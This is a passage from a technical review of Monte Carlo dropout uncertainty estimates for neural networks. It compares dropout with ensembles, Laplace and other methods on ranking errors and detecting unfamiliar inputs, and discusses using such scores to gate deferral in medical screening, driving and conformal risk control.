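The explanation seems to be that the images people disagree about are mostly the ones networks predict badly. The rank correlation between the true aleatoric uncertainty and the regret was 0.87, so a score that only finds ambiguous images will also find most of the regret. On this dataset, ranking by total risk was almost the same as ranking by regret (rank correlation 0.99). CIFAR-10H can therefore be used to show that a score finds bad predictions, but it is a poor test of whether the score separates ignorance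 from noise.

The difference was extreme when the task was only to name the most likely class. Paplhám and colleagues used scores matched to the loss for that task. Their epistemic score measures only how much the dropout passes disagree about which class is most likely, and their aleatoric score is each pass's uncertainty about its own top class, averaged over the passes.

| Method | Epistemic score | Aleatoric score |
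|---|---|---|
| Dropout, p = 0.1 | 0.868 | 0.100 |
| Dropout, p = 0.5 | 0.726 | 0.115 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.347 | 0.072 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.969 | 0.103 |

Laplace and dropout at 0.1 were close to random here, probably because both affect only the final layer, where small changes rarely alter which class comes first. If all 20 samples agree on the class for most images, those images tie at zero and the order among them is random. The ensemble's members disagree more often, so fewer images tie. The average uncertainty of the passes was nearly ideal for all four methods. For a user who wants to know whether the label is wrong, that average is probably the better starting point, and the spread is optional.

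Combining the two scores could in principle work better than using either alone, because the best gate for joint limits on risk and regret uses a weighted sum of the true components. Paplhám and colleagues measured how close each method's best weighted sum came to the ideal gates. Compared with the best single score, the weighted sum reduced the distance by 6% for dropout at a rate of 0.1, by 1% for dropout at a rate of 0.5, and by about 3% for the ensemble and for Laplace. The researchers chose the weights using the test images, so the gains would be smaller in practice.

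### Other pictures, other winners

Paplhám and colleagues repeated the ranking test on eight smaller collections of images of subjects such as plankton, tree species and microscopy, with several labels per image. Here they started from networks already trained on ImageNet, a large general image dataset. They trained each method twice, once on all of each image's labels and once on only the most common one. A ninth dataset consists of photographs of faces, each with many people's guesses of the person's age.

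| Method | CIFAR-10H | Eight collections, all opinions | Eight collections, one label | Face ages, all opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, p = 0.1 | 0.540 | 0.552 | 0.918 | 0.567 |
| Dropout, p = 0.5 | 0.557 | 0.552 | 0.872 | 0.486 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.478 | 0.513 | 0.820 | 0.731 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.476 | 0.523 | 0.930 | 0.791 |
| SWAG | 0.246 | 0.585 | 1.017 | 0.566 |
| Evidential network | 0.153 | 0.533 | 0.589 | 0.719 |

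These are all epistemic scores, and 1 again means a random order. SWAG's large lead on CIFAR-10H disappeared on the eight collections. When networks learned from one label per image on those collections, SWAG's ranking was no better than chance, and the rankings from dropout, the ensemble and Laplace were close to chance. The CIFAR-10 networks had also learned from single labels, so single labels alone can't explain the drop.

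The results behind these averages varied widely between collections. On one about pigs, dropout at 0.5 scored 1.026, slightly worse than random. On a collection of MRI scans it scored 0.655, well ahead of the ensemble's 1.011, but the rankings from different training runs on that collection were unrelated, so the lead is weak evidence for dropout.

On the face ages, dropout at 0.5 ranked second of fourteen methods and the ensemble eleventh. The rankings were consistent across training runs, with an average correlation of 0.92. The ensemble may have ranked low because of how the networks were built. Each network was a small head with a single hidden layer on top of a large network with fixed weights. The ensemble's members shared the same features and could differ only in the head, which removes much of the variety a deep ensemble is meant to provide. The same limitation often applies when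 people add uncertainty estimates to a large pretrained network.

The cleanest comparison between dropout and Laplace comes from the eight collections, where dropout with p = 0.1 and the Laplace approximation used the same trained network and differed only in how they produced the spread. When the networks were trained on all opinions, Laplace ranked regret better on seven of the eight collections, but the gap exceeded 0.03 on only two. The two methods are about equally good at finding a network's mistakes on familiar kinds of picture.

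### Unfamiliar images and new labels

The results were clearer for unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) images. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 0.5. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the "near" unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, and the "far" ones included handwritten digits, house numbers and textures.

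| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | Eight collections, all opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, p = 0.1 | 0.834 | 0.874 | 0.666 |
| Dropout, p = 0.5 | 0.837 | 0.893 | 0.680 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 | 0.929 | 0.790 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.872 | 0.907 | 0.843 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.921 |

DDU fits a probability density to the network's features and measures how unusual a new image's features are. This measure is similar to the density ratio that is ideal for the task, and DDU did very well at that task. But it came fourteenth of fifteen methods at ranking regret on the eight collections.

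With the same trained network, Laplace beat dropout at a rate of 0.1 on seven of the eight collections, often by a wide margin. Based on the formulas for the two spreads, this may be because only the Laplace variance contains the covariance of the weights, although both spreads use the image's features. That covariance is large in directions absent from the training features, so an image with an unusual combination of features can get a large Laplace spread. The dropout formula contains no record of which combinations occurred in training.

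Face ages were again an exception. Dropout at 0.5 had the best score on near images, which were drawings, dolls and animals with faces (0.675, against 0.620 for the ensemble and 0.563 for Laplace). But all three scores are low. A simple classifier trained on the same features, with examples of both kinds of image, told them apart with an AUROC of 0.98, so the features contained information that the uncertainty scores mostly failed to capture.

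In an active learning test, Paplhám and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added the 1,000 highest-scoring images in each of nine rounds. Average accuracy over the rounds was 78.6% with dropout at 0.1, 77.7% with dropout at 0.5, 77.5% with Laplace and 77.6% with images chosen at random. The ensemble reached 83.1%, but part of that lead comes from averaging five networks, which usually predicts better than using one, rather than from its choice of images.

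The comparison is fairer on the face data because each method has its own random baseline. The error in guessed age started at about 6.3 years for every method. Over ten rounds, choosing by the spread lowered it by an average of 0.23 years for the ensemble, 0.20 and 0.24 years for the two dropout versions, and 0.15 years for Laplace. Dropout and the ensemble were about equally useful.

Even a perfect measure of regret would have been a poor guide to which images to label. Paplhám and colleagues also tested this, using the human labels to calculate each candidate image's true regret. On seven of the eight smaller collections (the eighth had too few images for this test), choosing images by ordinary scores from the same network led to higher accuracy than choosing them by true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. Active learning results are therefore hard to use as evidence about what a score measures.

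Older comparisons mostly favoured ensembles. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* cites Ovadia and colleagues (2019) and Ashukha and colleagues (2020) for ensembles' strong performance across a range of tasks. Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) then compared nineteen methods on one set of trained models and found that different methods suited different tasks. None of these comparisons measured regret, so a method could do well in them by detecting unusual images or predicting accurately. Such results are a poor guide to performance on regret. In the CIFAR-10H rankings, the order of the fourteen methods on near out-of-distribution images had a correlation of only 0.18 with their order on regret.

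### Classes with known probabilities

In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) used artificial data, which remove the doubt about human labels. They generated points on a plane from two overlapping classes, with the true chance of each class depending only on the distance from the centre. They trained six methods on between 250 and 10,000 points. Four used neural networks, including dropout sampling and an ensemble. The other two were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture model, which describes each class as a blend of simple shapes, with the number of shapes estimated from the data.

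All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where there were plenty of data. When a method gave points a 70% probability of belonging to class one, about 70% of them did. As the training set grew, average uncertainty on the test set rose for the evidential network but fell or stayed level for the other methods.

The next test used points far outside the training data. Nearly all training points lay within 30 units of the centre, and the test points lay either 80 to 120 or 700 to 1,000 units from it. The two non-neural methods became more uncertain at these distances, but the standard deviations across dropout passes and across the ensemble were both about zero.

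This result differs from the carbon dioxide experiment, in which dropout's band widened without limit beyond the data. Both networks used ReLU units, but a classifier's last step squeezes raw scores into probabilities. Suppose that one pass gives a raw score of 0.1 times the distance from the data and another gives 0.3 times the distance. At a distance of 10, the scores are 1 and 3, and the probabilities of class one are 0.73 and 0.95. At a distance of 100, the scores are 10 and 30, which are ten times further apart, but both probabilities are above 0.9999. Far from the data, the probabilities differ noticeably only if some passes favour one class and some the other.

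On one of the two main datasets, the networks' confident extrapolations at the edge of the data happened to match the true probability almost exactly, although no evidence supported them. In an extra experiment with two identical classes, where the true probability is one half everywhere, only the mixture model was highly uncertain far from the data.

Grefsrud and colleagues also explain why good calibration does not protect against overconfidence where data are sparse. If a region has only one known example, and it belongs to class one, the unbiased estimate gives class one a probability of 100% with no uncertainty, and calibration tests favor this estimate. Starting from a flat prior instead gives a probability of two thirds with a standard deviation of 0.24. The second estimate is more sensible for a single example, but it is biased, and the two cautious methods did score worse on calibration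 at the sparse edges of the data. Those edges contain few test points, so an average over the whole test set barely reflects the results there.

They warn against generalising beyond their three datasets. But the argument about saturating probabilities is more general than the experiment, and it is a reason to look at the spread of the raw scores as well as the mutual information.

### Pretrained networks and language models

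In *Evidential Transformation Network*, Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) propose a way to turn an existing network into an evidential one and compare it with dropout, ensembles and Laplace. Every method had to adapt a pretrained network with a small dataset. On CIFAR-10, for example, the original network was trained on 95% of the training images, leaving 5% for the adaptation.

Disagreement among the ensemble's members was a poor guide to unfamiliar images in this setting. Chun and colleagues score methods by the area under the precision–recall curve, with a maximum of 100. Guessing scores about 50 if unfamiliar and familiar images are equally common. For telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, the ensemble's mutual information, which measures this disagreement, scored 48.7, against 78.1 for dropout and 84.6 for Laplace. The ensemble's averaged confidence still worked well, scoring 85.8. Paplhám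 and colleagues, who trained every member from scratch, had found the ensemble better than both dropout and Laplace on the same pair of datasets. Members that all adapt the same pretrained network would start out very similar, which may be why their disagreement carried no information here.

The language-model results are the most relevant to current systems. Chun and colleagues trained the openly available language model Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, RACE and OBQA, then tested whether each score could separate those questions from ones about mathematics, computer science and health. "Confidence" in the table is the highest probability in the averaged prediction.

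| Method | RACE, accuracy | RACE, by confidence | RACE, by mutual information | OBQA, accuracy | OBQA, by confidence | OBQA, by mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | 89.5% | 96.0 | – | 87.1% | 89.8 | – |
| Dropout | 89.7% | 96.6 | 96.3 | 86.4% | 89.0 | 82.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 85.8% | 94.3 | 91.4 | 83.5% | 87.1 | 83.7 |

Dropout clearly beat the ensemble at spotting unfamiliar questions with RACE, and the two were close with OBQA. But the confidence of one ordinary model, which needed only a single pass, did about as well as dropout's spread with RACE and much better with OBQA. On CIFAR-10, the confidence of one fine-tuned network also found unfamiliar images about as well as dropout's mutual information did.

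These figures deserve some caution, partly because the adaptation damaged several of the rivals. The damage was worst on ImageNet, where the original network was right 79.6% of the time, the ensemble 27.0% and the dropout network 41.1%. An uncertainty score from a network damaged this way is weak evidence about the method. Some entries also look like mistakes. The same pair of numbers appears under the ensemble for one dataset and under dropout for another. On ImageNet, Laplace answers 69.8% correctly but scores 0.13 at separating right answers from wrong ones, when the lowest possible score, from ranking every wrong answer at the top, would be about 48. The Laplace results for the language model have the same problem, so the table omits them.

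Chun and colleagues' main complaint about dropout sampling is that it is slow, since it needs many passes through a very large model. Paplhám and colleagues' version with p = 0.1 would avoid most of the extra running time, because only the final layer has to run again.

### Retraining as the reference

Regret measures how wrong a network is. The spread is meant to show something closer to how differently the network might have turned out. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* builds a reference for this by giving every training example a random weight, training a network on the reweighted data, repeating this many times, and calculating the mutual information from the networks' predictions.

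The paper proves that this agrees with the exact Bayesian value as the data grow, if the model can express the truth and meets some classical conditions. For two classes, both are then approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{2\,p\,(1-p)},$$

where p is the true probability and Var(p̂) is how much the prediction would vary between datasets. A standard deviation of 0.05 gives 0.005 nats if p is 0.5 and 0.026 nats if p is 0.95. The same wobble counts for five times as much when the outcome is nearly certain, because there is more to gain from finding out. In a small logistic regression, where sampling from the actual posterior is easy, the two measures agreed closely. Large networks don't meet the conditions, so for them retraining is a sensible reference without a proof behind it.

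Retraining also lets researchers split the uncertainty by source. When several networks train on the same reweighted data from different random starts, their disagreement comes from the randomness of training. The remaining differences, between networks trained on different reweightings, come from which examples happened to be collected. A deep ensemble measures only the uncertainty from training. In the paper's experiments with deep classifiers, that was the larger part, which would explain why ensembles do well even though they never vary the data.

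In the one-weight model, by contrast, all the uncertainty came from the data, so the ensemble showed no spread. An ensemble's spread can therefore capture nearly all of the uncertainty or miss much of it, depending on the model. Dropout sampling varies neither the data nor the starting weights, so if its spread reflects uncertainty from either source, it does so indirectly, through the weights that a single training run produced.

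Comparing retrained models also misses their bias, the error that they all share. Jiménez and colleagues (2026), whose work Paplhám and colleagues summarise, retrained models on many datasets from an artificial process whose true values were known. They found that the methods they tested captured only part of the variance between the retrained models and none of their bias.

Suppose the right answer is 10, and retraining gives predictions of 6 half the time and 8 the other half. The average prediction is 7, so the squared bias is 9 and the variance is 1. The average squared error is 10, so even a spread that matched the variance exactly would account for only a tenth of it. Straight lines fitted to a curve have this problem because none of them can follow the bend. A group of networks that had all learned the same wrong shortcut would have it too, whether they came from dropout masks, different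 random starts or fresh data.

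## Whether the spread can gate safety-relevant decisions

A score that captures only part of a network's error can still help decide which answers a person should check. A gated system acts on an answer only when the score is below a threshold and otherwise sends it to a person, so it can fail by acting on a wrong answer or by sending a person a right one. A lower threshold prevents more wrong actions but also sends people more right answers.

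### The arithmetic of a gate

In an invented example, a network handles 10,000 cases and gets 500 of them (5%) wrong. Staff can review 2,000 cases, so the system defers the 20% with the highest scores and acts on the other 8,000. The number of errors that get through depends on how well the score ranks the cases. With the moderately good ranking in the table, 60% of the errors are among the deferred cases.

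| Ranking | Wrong answers acted on | Right answers deferred | Error rate when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 400 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Moderately good | 200 | 1,700 | 2.5% |
| Perfect | 0 | 1,500 | 0% |

Even a perfect ranking defers 1,500 right answers, because 2,000 answers are deferred and only 500 are wrong. The moderately good ranking halves the error rate, but 85% of the answers that staff review are right.

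Real rankings can be weaker than that. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tests networks that predict whether a student will answer a question correctly, and sends the 20% of predictions with the highest variance across dropout passes to a teacher. Accuracy on the rest rises by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points. The deferred predictions are wrong 1.45 to 1.60 times as often as the others, so the gate catches 27% to 29% of the errors, compared with 20% for a random gate. In the invented example, a gate of this quality would miss about 360 errors.

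Suppose the system also receives 400 cases of a kind missing from the training data. The network gets half of them wrong, but its spread on them is ordinary, so 380 fall below the threshold and the system acts on about 190 more wrong answers. With the moderately good ranking, this raises the total number of wrong answers acted on from 200 to 390. The share of cases deferred falls only from 20% to 19.4%, so somebody who monitors only that share would not notice the problem.

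### Ranking, threshold and alarm

A useful gate needs a score that ranks wrong answers above right ones, a threshold that keeps the same meaning over time, and a way to flag unfamiliar inputs. Dropout sampling has known weaknesses in all three.

The ranking doesn't depend on the overall size of the spread, so much of the dispute about the posterior is irrelevant to it. The ranking can still be wrong, because in regression the spread tends to follow the size of the prediction, and in any task the thinned networks can share errors.

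The threshold is more fragile than the ranking. By the formula for one hidden layer, raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies every spread by 1.5 if the average prediction and each unit's share of it stay the same. This preserves the ranking, but a gate with the old threshold now defers every case whose spread used to exceed two thirds of that threshold. If the spreads follow an exponential distribution, a gate that deferred 20% of cases now defers 34%. Lowering the rate from 0.2 to 0.1 instead reduces the share deferred from 20% to 9%, and more wrong answers pass. Retraining can also shift the spreads even if the dropout rate stays the same, since they don't shrink predictably as data accumulate.

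A threshold on the spread may not flag unfamiliar inputs at all, because the spread can stay nearly flat across gaps in the data, and a classifier can give the same prediction on every pass for inputs far from the data.

### Referring eye scans

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, and doctors screen for it with photographs of the eye. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained networks to separate healthy from diseased eyes on a dataset with 35,126 training photographs. The networks had dropout at a rate of 0.2 after every convolutional layer. Leibig and colleagues then ranked 53,576 test photographs by the standard deviation of the disease probability across passes.

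When the task was to detect even mild disease, referring the 20% of photographs with the largest spread to a doctor raised accuracy on the rest from about 87% to at least 90%. The referred photographs therefore included nearly 40% of the errors, about twice as many as random referral would have caught.

The plain softmax score did much worse. Leibig and colleagues measured how well the network separated diseased from healthy eyes in the photographs it kept. For mild disease, referring up to about 30% of photographs by the entropy of a single ordinary pass gave worse results than referring at random. They conclude that the task needs a Bayesian method. However, the entropy of the averaged prediction, which doesn't measure disagreement between passes, worked about as well as the standard deviation across passes, so the benefit may come mostly from averaging. The single pass may also have been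 an unusually weak baseline, because Gal and Ghahramani had found that it approximates the average badly in networks with dropout after convolutional layers.

Many of the referred photographs were borderline cases. At one threshold, nearly 20% of them came from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, compared with about 8% of the photographs the system kept. Referring such cases is useful in a clinic, but the system seems to be finding ambiguous cases more than gaps in what the network has learned.

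Leibig and colleagues also showed the networks 49,101 photographs of everyday objects. The spread was higher on average than for retinal photographs, but many of those had a high spread too, so it did not separate the two groups well. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it, separated them better. It was trained on the features of retinal photographs, and it rebuilt the features of everyday photographs with clearly larger errors.

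A more realistic change is to use photographs from a new country. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks on photographs from the United States, then tested them on 42,670 more from the same source and on 2,929 from India, where clinics used different equipment. They ranked photographs by the entropy of the averaged prediction, using five passes for dropout sampling. The table shows the results of deferring the most uncertain half of each test set. The share of errors that pass the gate is calculated from the accuracies, and a random gate would pass 50%.

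| Method | US accuracy, before and after deferring | US errors that pass | India accuracy, before and after deferring | India errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 90.9% → 97.4% | 14% | 86.8% → 88.1% | 45% |
| Plain network | 88.6% → 95.9% | 18% | 86.2% → 87.6% | 45% |
| Ensemble of three | 90.3% → 97.2% | 14% | 87.5% → 92.4% | 30% |

Dropout sampling caught most of the errors on US photographs, but on Indian ones it was barely better than chance and no better than the plain network. A method with a separate Gaussian for every weight missed only 25% of the errors on the Indian photographs, although it was less accurate than the other three methods on the US ones.

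AUROC, the usual summary of a screening test, would not have revealed this failure. Before any deferral, the dropout network separated diseased from healthy eyes better in India (AUROC 0.940) than in the United States (0.914).

The gate sometimes works on unfamiliar images. Band and colleagues also trained networks without any severe cases and tested them on 3,524 photographs of severe disease. With dropout sampling, the system had to defer about half of the photographs to reach 100% accuracy on the rest, while the plain network had to defer nearly 70%. Severe disease often looks like a stronger form of moderate disease, so the networks had learned something relevant to it.

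### Software supervisors

Software engineers sometimes call this kind of gate a supervisor. Weiss and Tonella (2021) point out in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* that nobody can collect a representative sample of the errors a system will make in use before they happen. They therefore set the threshold from false alarms alone, so that the supervisor rejects about 1%, 5% or 10% of the correct answers in a validation set.

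Weiss and Tonella compared scores from single networks, dropout sampling and ensembles on handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs and ImageNet. Each dataset had an ordinary test set and one with corrupted images. They rated each supervisor, which uses a score to accept or reject inputs, by combining the accuracy on accepted inputs with the share of inputs accepted, then averaged the ranks.

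On the three datasets with networks trained for the study, the largest softmax probability from a single pass had an average rank of 5.1 among eleven scores, where lower is better. The four dropout scores ranked between 5.8 and 6.4, and the best ensemble score ranked 3.9. The ImageNet comparison used networks that others had trained and included no ensembles. There, the averaged confidence from dropout sampling came first of seven scores with an average rank of 3.3, just ahead of the plain softmax at 3.6, and mutual information came last at 5.1.

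Weiss and Tonella conclude that single networks can be a good compromise between performance and computation. This contradicts the poor result for the plain softmax in the eye scans, so a deployer can't assume either result will carry over. Chun and colleagues also found, in their language-model comparison, that one ordinary pass could match or beat dropout's spread.

The table gives their figures for a supervisor with a fixed threshold, set to reject about 10% of right answers in validation. It shows the wrong answers that the supervisor accepts, as a share of all inputs.

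| Dataset and score | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, plain softmax | about 1% | about 2% |
| Digits, dropout mutual information | about 1% | about 5% |
| ImageNet, plain softmax | 13% | 14% |
| ImageNet, dropout mutual information | 15% | 19% |

When the digit images were corrupted, the share of inputs the supervisors accepted fell from about 88% to 48% for the softmax and 55% for mutual information. But mutual information accepted more than twice as many misclassified digits as the softmax did.

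### Recent medical studies

Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, tested a gate on brain scans that showed one of three kinds of tumour or none. The gate scored each image by the entropy of the average prediction over 20 dropout passes. With each of two network designs, deferring 5% of the 1,112 test images raised accuracy from about 96% on all the images to 98% on the rest. The gate deferred about 56 images, of which roughly 20 were errors, about half of all the errors.

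It is less clear whether dropout sampling was responsible for the deferral results. Sharma found that a separate confidence output had collapsed to a nearly constant value, but did not report deferral results for the plain softmax score. The study also did not test unfamiliar images. All the scans came from one public collection without patient identifiers, so scans of the same patient may be in both the training and test sets.

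A similar gate failed badly on cough recordings. In *SECURE-AI* (2026), the average entropy after 20 dropout passes was higher for right answers (0.571) than for wrong ones (0.451), the reverse of what a gate needs. Keeping only the lowest-entropy half of the predictions cut accuracy by 17.8 percentage points. The paper attributes this to false positives that the network repeats on every pass, without variation between passes. The averaged prediction was close to the ordinary network's, so a single pass would probably have ranked the cases about as badly.

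Both of these studies used the entropy of the averaged prediction, which also includes noise. Their results therefore say little about whether the spread itself measures ignorance. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* does use mutual information, on a task in which a network marks the blood vessels in a photograph of the retina and the gate defers individual pixels. The paper compares three ways of turning the same dropout scores into decisions:

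| Rule | Pixels deferred | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all images | 33.4% | 49% |
| The most uncertain quarter of each image | 25.0% | 43% |
| Spread multiplied by closeness to 0.5 | 10.9% | 46% |

The third rule multiplies the spread by a number that is 1 when the predicted probability of a vessel is 0.5 and falls to 0 when the probability is 0 or 1. It catches slightly more errors than the single threshold while deferring a third as many pixels. Part of this gain may come from how close the probability is to 0.5, which can be calculated from a plain network's output without dropout passes. The main comparison does not include a gate based on the plain network's probabilities.

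Disagreement across flipped or rotated versions of the same image worked much better in the paper than dropout sampling. The network ran on six versions of each image, and each pixel was scored by how much its predictions varied. An erroneous pixel had a higher score than a correct one 88% of the time, compared with 72% for dropout sampling and 83% for an ensemble of five. Deferring a quarter of each image by this score let only 15% of the errors pass. The paper attributes this to errors clustering at the edges of vessels and in thin vessels, where small changes to the image can flip the answer. The test set had only 20 images and the thresholds came from four, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

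The same study adjusted the probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant to match its confidence to its accuracy. This left the ranking of the dropout scores unchanged, so improving calibration does not necessarily improve a gate based on those scores.

### What deferring costs

*MPD²-Router* (2026), a paper on screening for the eye disease glaucoma, argues that a system must also consider whether the person who receives a deferred case is likely to improve the outcome. The discussion so far has assumed that deferring an error corrects it.

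In the invented example, the moderately good gate deferred 2,000 cases, of which the network got 300 wrong. The gate reduces total errors only if the reviewers get fewer than 300 of these cases (15%) wrong. A score that finds ambiguous cases sends reviewers cases they also find hard, so their error rate on a random sample of cases is the wrong figure to use here.

A self-driving car can't always wait for a person to take over, so it needs an automatic fallback. *Centaur* (2025) studies systems in which a network plans the car's path from sensor data. Switching to a cautious fallback when uncertainty was high lowered the overall driving score, whichever measure of uncertainty triggered the switch. Detecting more of the failures lowered the score further, because the fallback paths were so conservative. Adjusting the network during the drive worked better than replacing its plan.

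To gate a safety decision, the spread also has to track the relevant danger. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes a baseline that samples several planned paths with dropout and measures how far apart their endpoints are. The endpoints can vary widely on an empty road without any risk of collision, and they can coincide on a path that leads into another car.

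### Setting the threshold on held-out cases

A threshold can come with a guarantee even if the score has no Bayesian meaning. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, describe one way to get this, conformal prediction, for signals from the optical pulse sensors in devices such as smartwatches. For classification, it works as follows:

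1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits badly, such as one minus its softmax probability.
2. Calculate the score of the true label for each of n held-out cases that played no part in training.
3. Choose a permitted error rate α. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, list every label whose score is at most q.

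The list contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. The proof assumes only that the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. With 999 held-out cases and α = 5%, q is the 950th lowest held-out score, so the true label's score is at most q with probability at least 950/1,000.

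A system could act when the list has exactly one label and defer otherwise. But the 95% applies to all inputs, including the deferred ones. If the system acts on a fifth of its cases and the 5% that fail are all among them, a quarter of its actions are wrong.

The same counting argument can limit wrong actions directly, which is a simple form of risk control. Suppose the network gets 100 of 1,999 held-out cases wrong, and the system may act on a wrong answer in at most 2% of all cases. With the new case included there are 2,000 cases, and 2% of that is 40, so the threshold is the 40th-lowest score among the 100 wrong answers. The system acts only when a score is below the threshold.

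This works because the new case is equally likely to be any of the 2,000 cases, counting the held-out ones and itself. The system acts wrongly on the new case only if it is one of the 40 lowest-scoring wrong answers among the 2,000, and the probability of that is at most 40/2,000, or 2%.

This proof uses nothing about the score except that the same procedure produced it for every case. A posterior variance, a dropout spread and a random number all satisfy it. What the quality of the ranking changes is how often the system can act:

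| Ranking | Coverage | Error rate when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 5% |
| Moderately good | 80% | 2.5% |
| Perfect | 97% | 2.1% |

With a random ranking, the system meets its error limit only by refusing most cases, and its actions are no more reliable than they were without a gate. A deployer who cares about the error rate when the system acts should therefore check coverage, the share of cases it acts on, as well as the guarantee.

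The 2% is also an average over possible sets of held-out cases. With this many cases, the true rate will often be between about 1.7% and 2.3%.

### When the guarantee lapses

The proof fails if new inputs come from a different source than the held-out ones. In the invented example, the 400 unfamiliar cases raise the share of cases with a wrong action from 2% to about 3.8%, with the threshold unchanged. In a real example, the corrupted digits, the share of wrong answers accepted using mutual information rose about fivefold.

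Retraining the network or changing the dropout rate breaks the guarantee as well, because the old and new scores come from different procedures. Scoring the held-out cases again and setting a new threshold easily fixes this. A new kind of input is harder to handle, since a valid threshold would need labelled examples of it.

Even without any change, an average can hide poor results for one group. If the system acts on 7,200 common cases with a 1% error rate and 800 rare ones with an 11% error rate, the overall error rate is 2%. Harris and colleagues report this kind of problem in detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Calibration methods made the class probabilities reliable overall, but reliability within each class was poor. For blood pressure estimates, reliability was worst when the test patients were absent from the training data, as is normal for a new user of a device.

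### Checks for a deployer

Anyone who wants to use dropout sampling as a gate should first compare it, at the same coverage, with scores that take less compute. These should include a random order and the plain softmax score from a single pass, preferably from a network the same team has trained well without dropout. The comparison should also evaluate the spread separately from the entropy of the averaged prediction. If the softmax score catches as many errors, the extra passes are unnecessary.

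The test cases must be independent of the training data. An early version of Sharma's system reached 98.9% accuracy because near-identical images were in both the training and test sets. All recordings from one patient should go into the same set, because otherwise the accuracy and the threshold will look better than they are.

The ranking also needs testing within groups. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined monitors that seemed good at predicting when a driving network's planned heading would be wrong. Such errors were rare on straight roads and common in turns, so the driving command alone predicted them with an AUROC of 0.795. The monitors had mostly learned to recognise turns. A dropout score could likewise seem to predict errors when it only separates blurred scans from sharp ones. Harris and colleagues recommend checking reliability by class and by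 signal quality, and plotting it to see where a model is overconfident or underconfident.

To test the gate on unfamiliar inputs, the deployer should hold out entire hospitals, cameras or regions and apply the fixed threshold to them. If the gate is instead allowed to defer the same share of each new dataset, the test won't reveal that the threshold has stopped working. The spread often fails to respond to unfamiliar inputs, so it seems unwise to rely on it as the only warning. A separate detector that models the inputs or their features, such as the autoencoder in the eye study, can run alongside it.

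The threshold applies only to one trained network, one dropout rate and one number of passes, so changing any of these requires a new threshold. Random masks also make borderline cases unstable. Sharma found that repeating the passes on the same trained network changed about one answer in 1,112. Fixing the masks makes a decision reproducible, and so easier to investigate later, but not more accurate.

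After deployment, reviewers normally see only the cases that the gate defers, so they miss wrong actions in the other cases unless they also review a random sample of those. The sample has to be large if errors are dangerous. If a random sample of 300 contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing at the same confidence level that fewer than one action in 10,000 is wrong would require about 30,000 reviewed cases with no errors.
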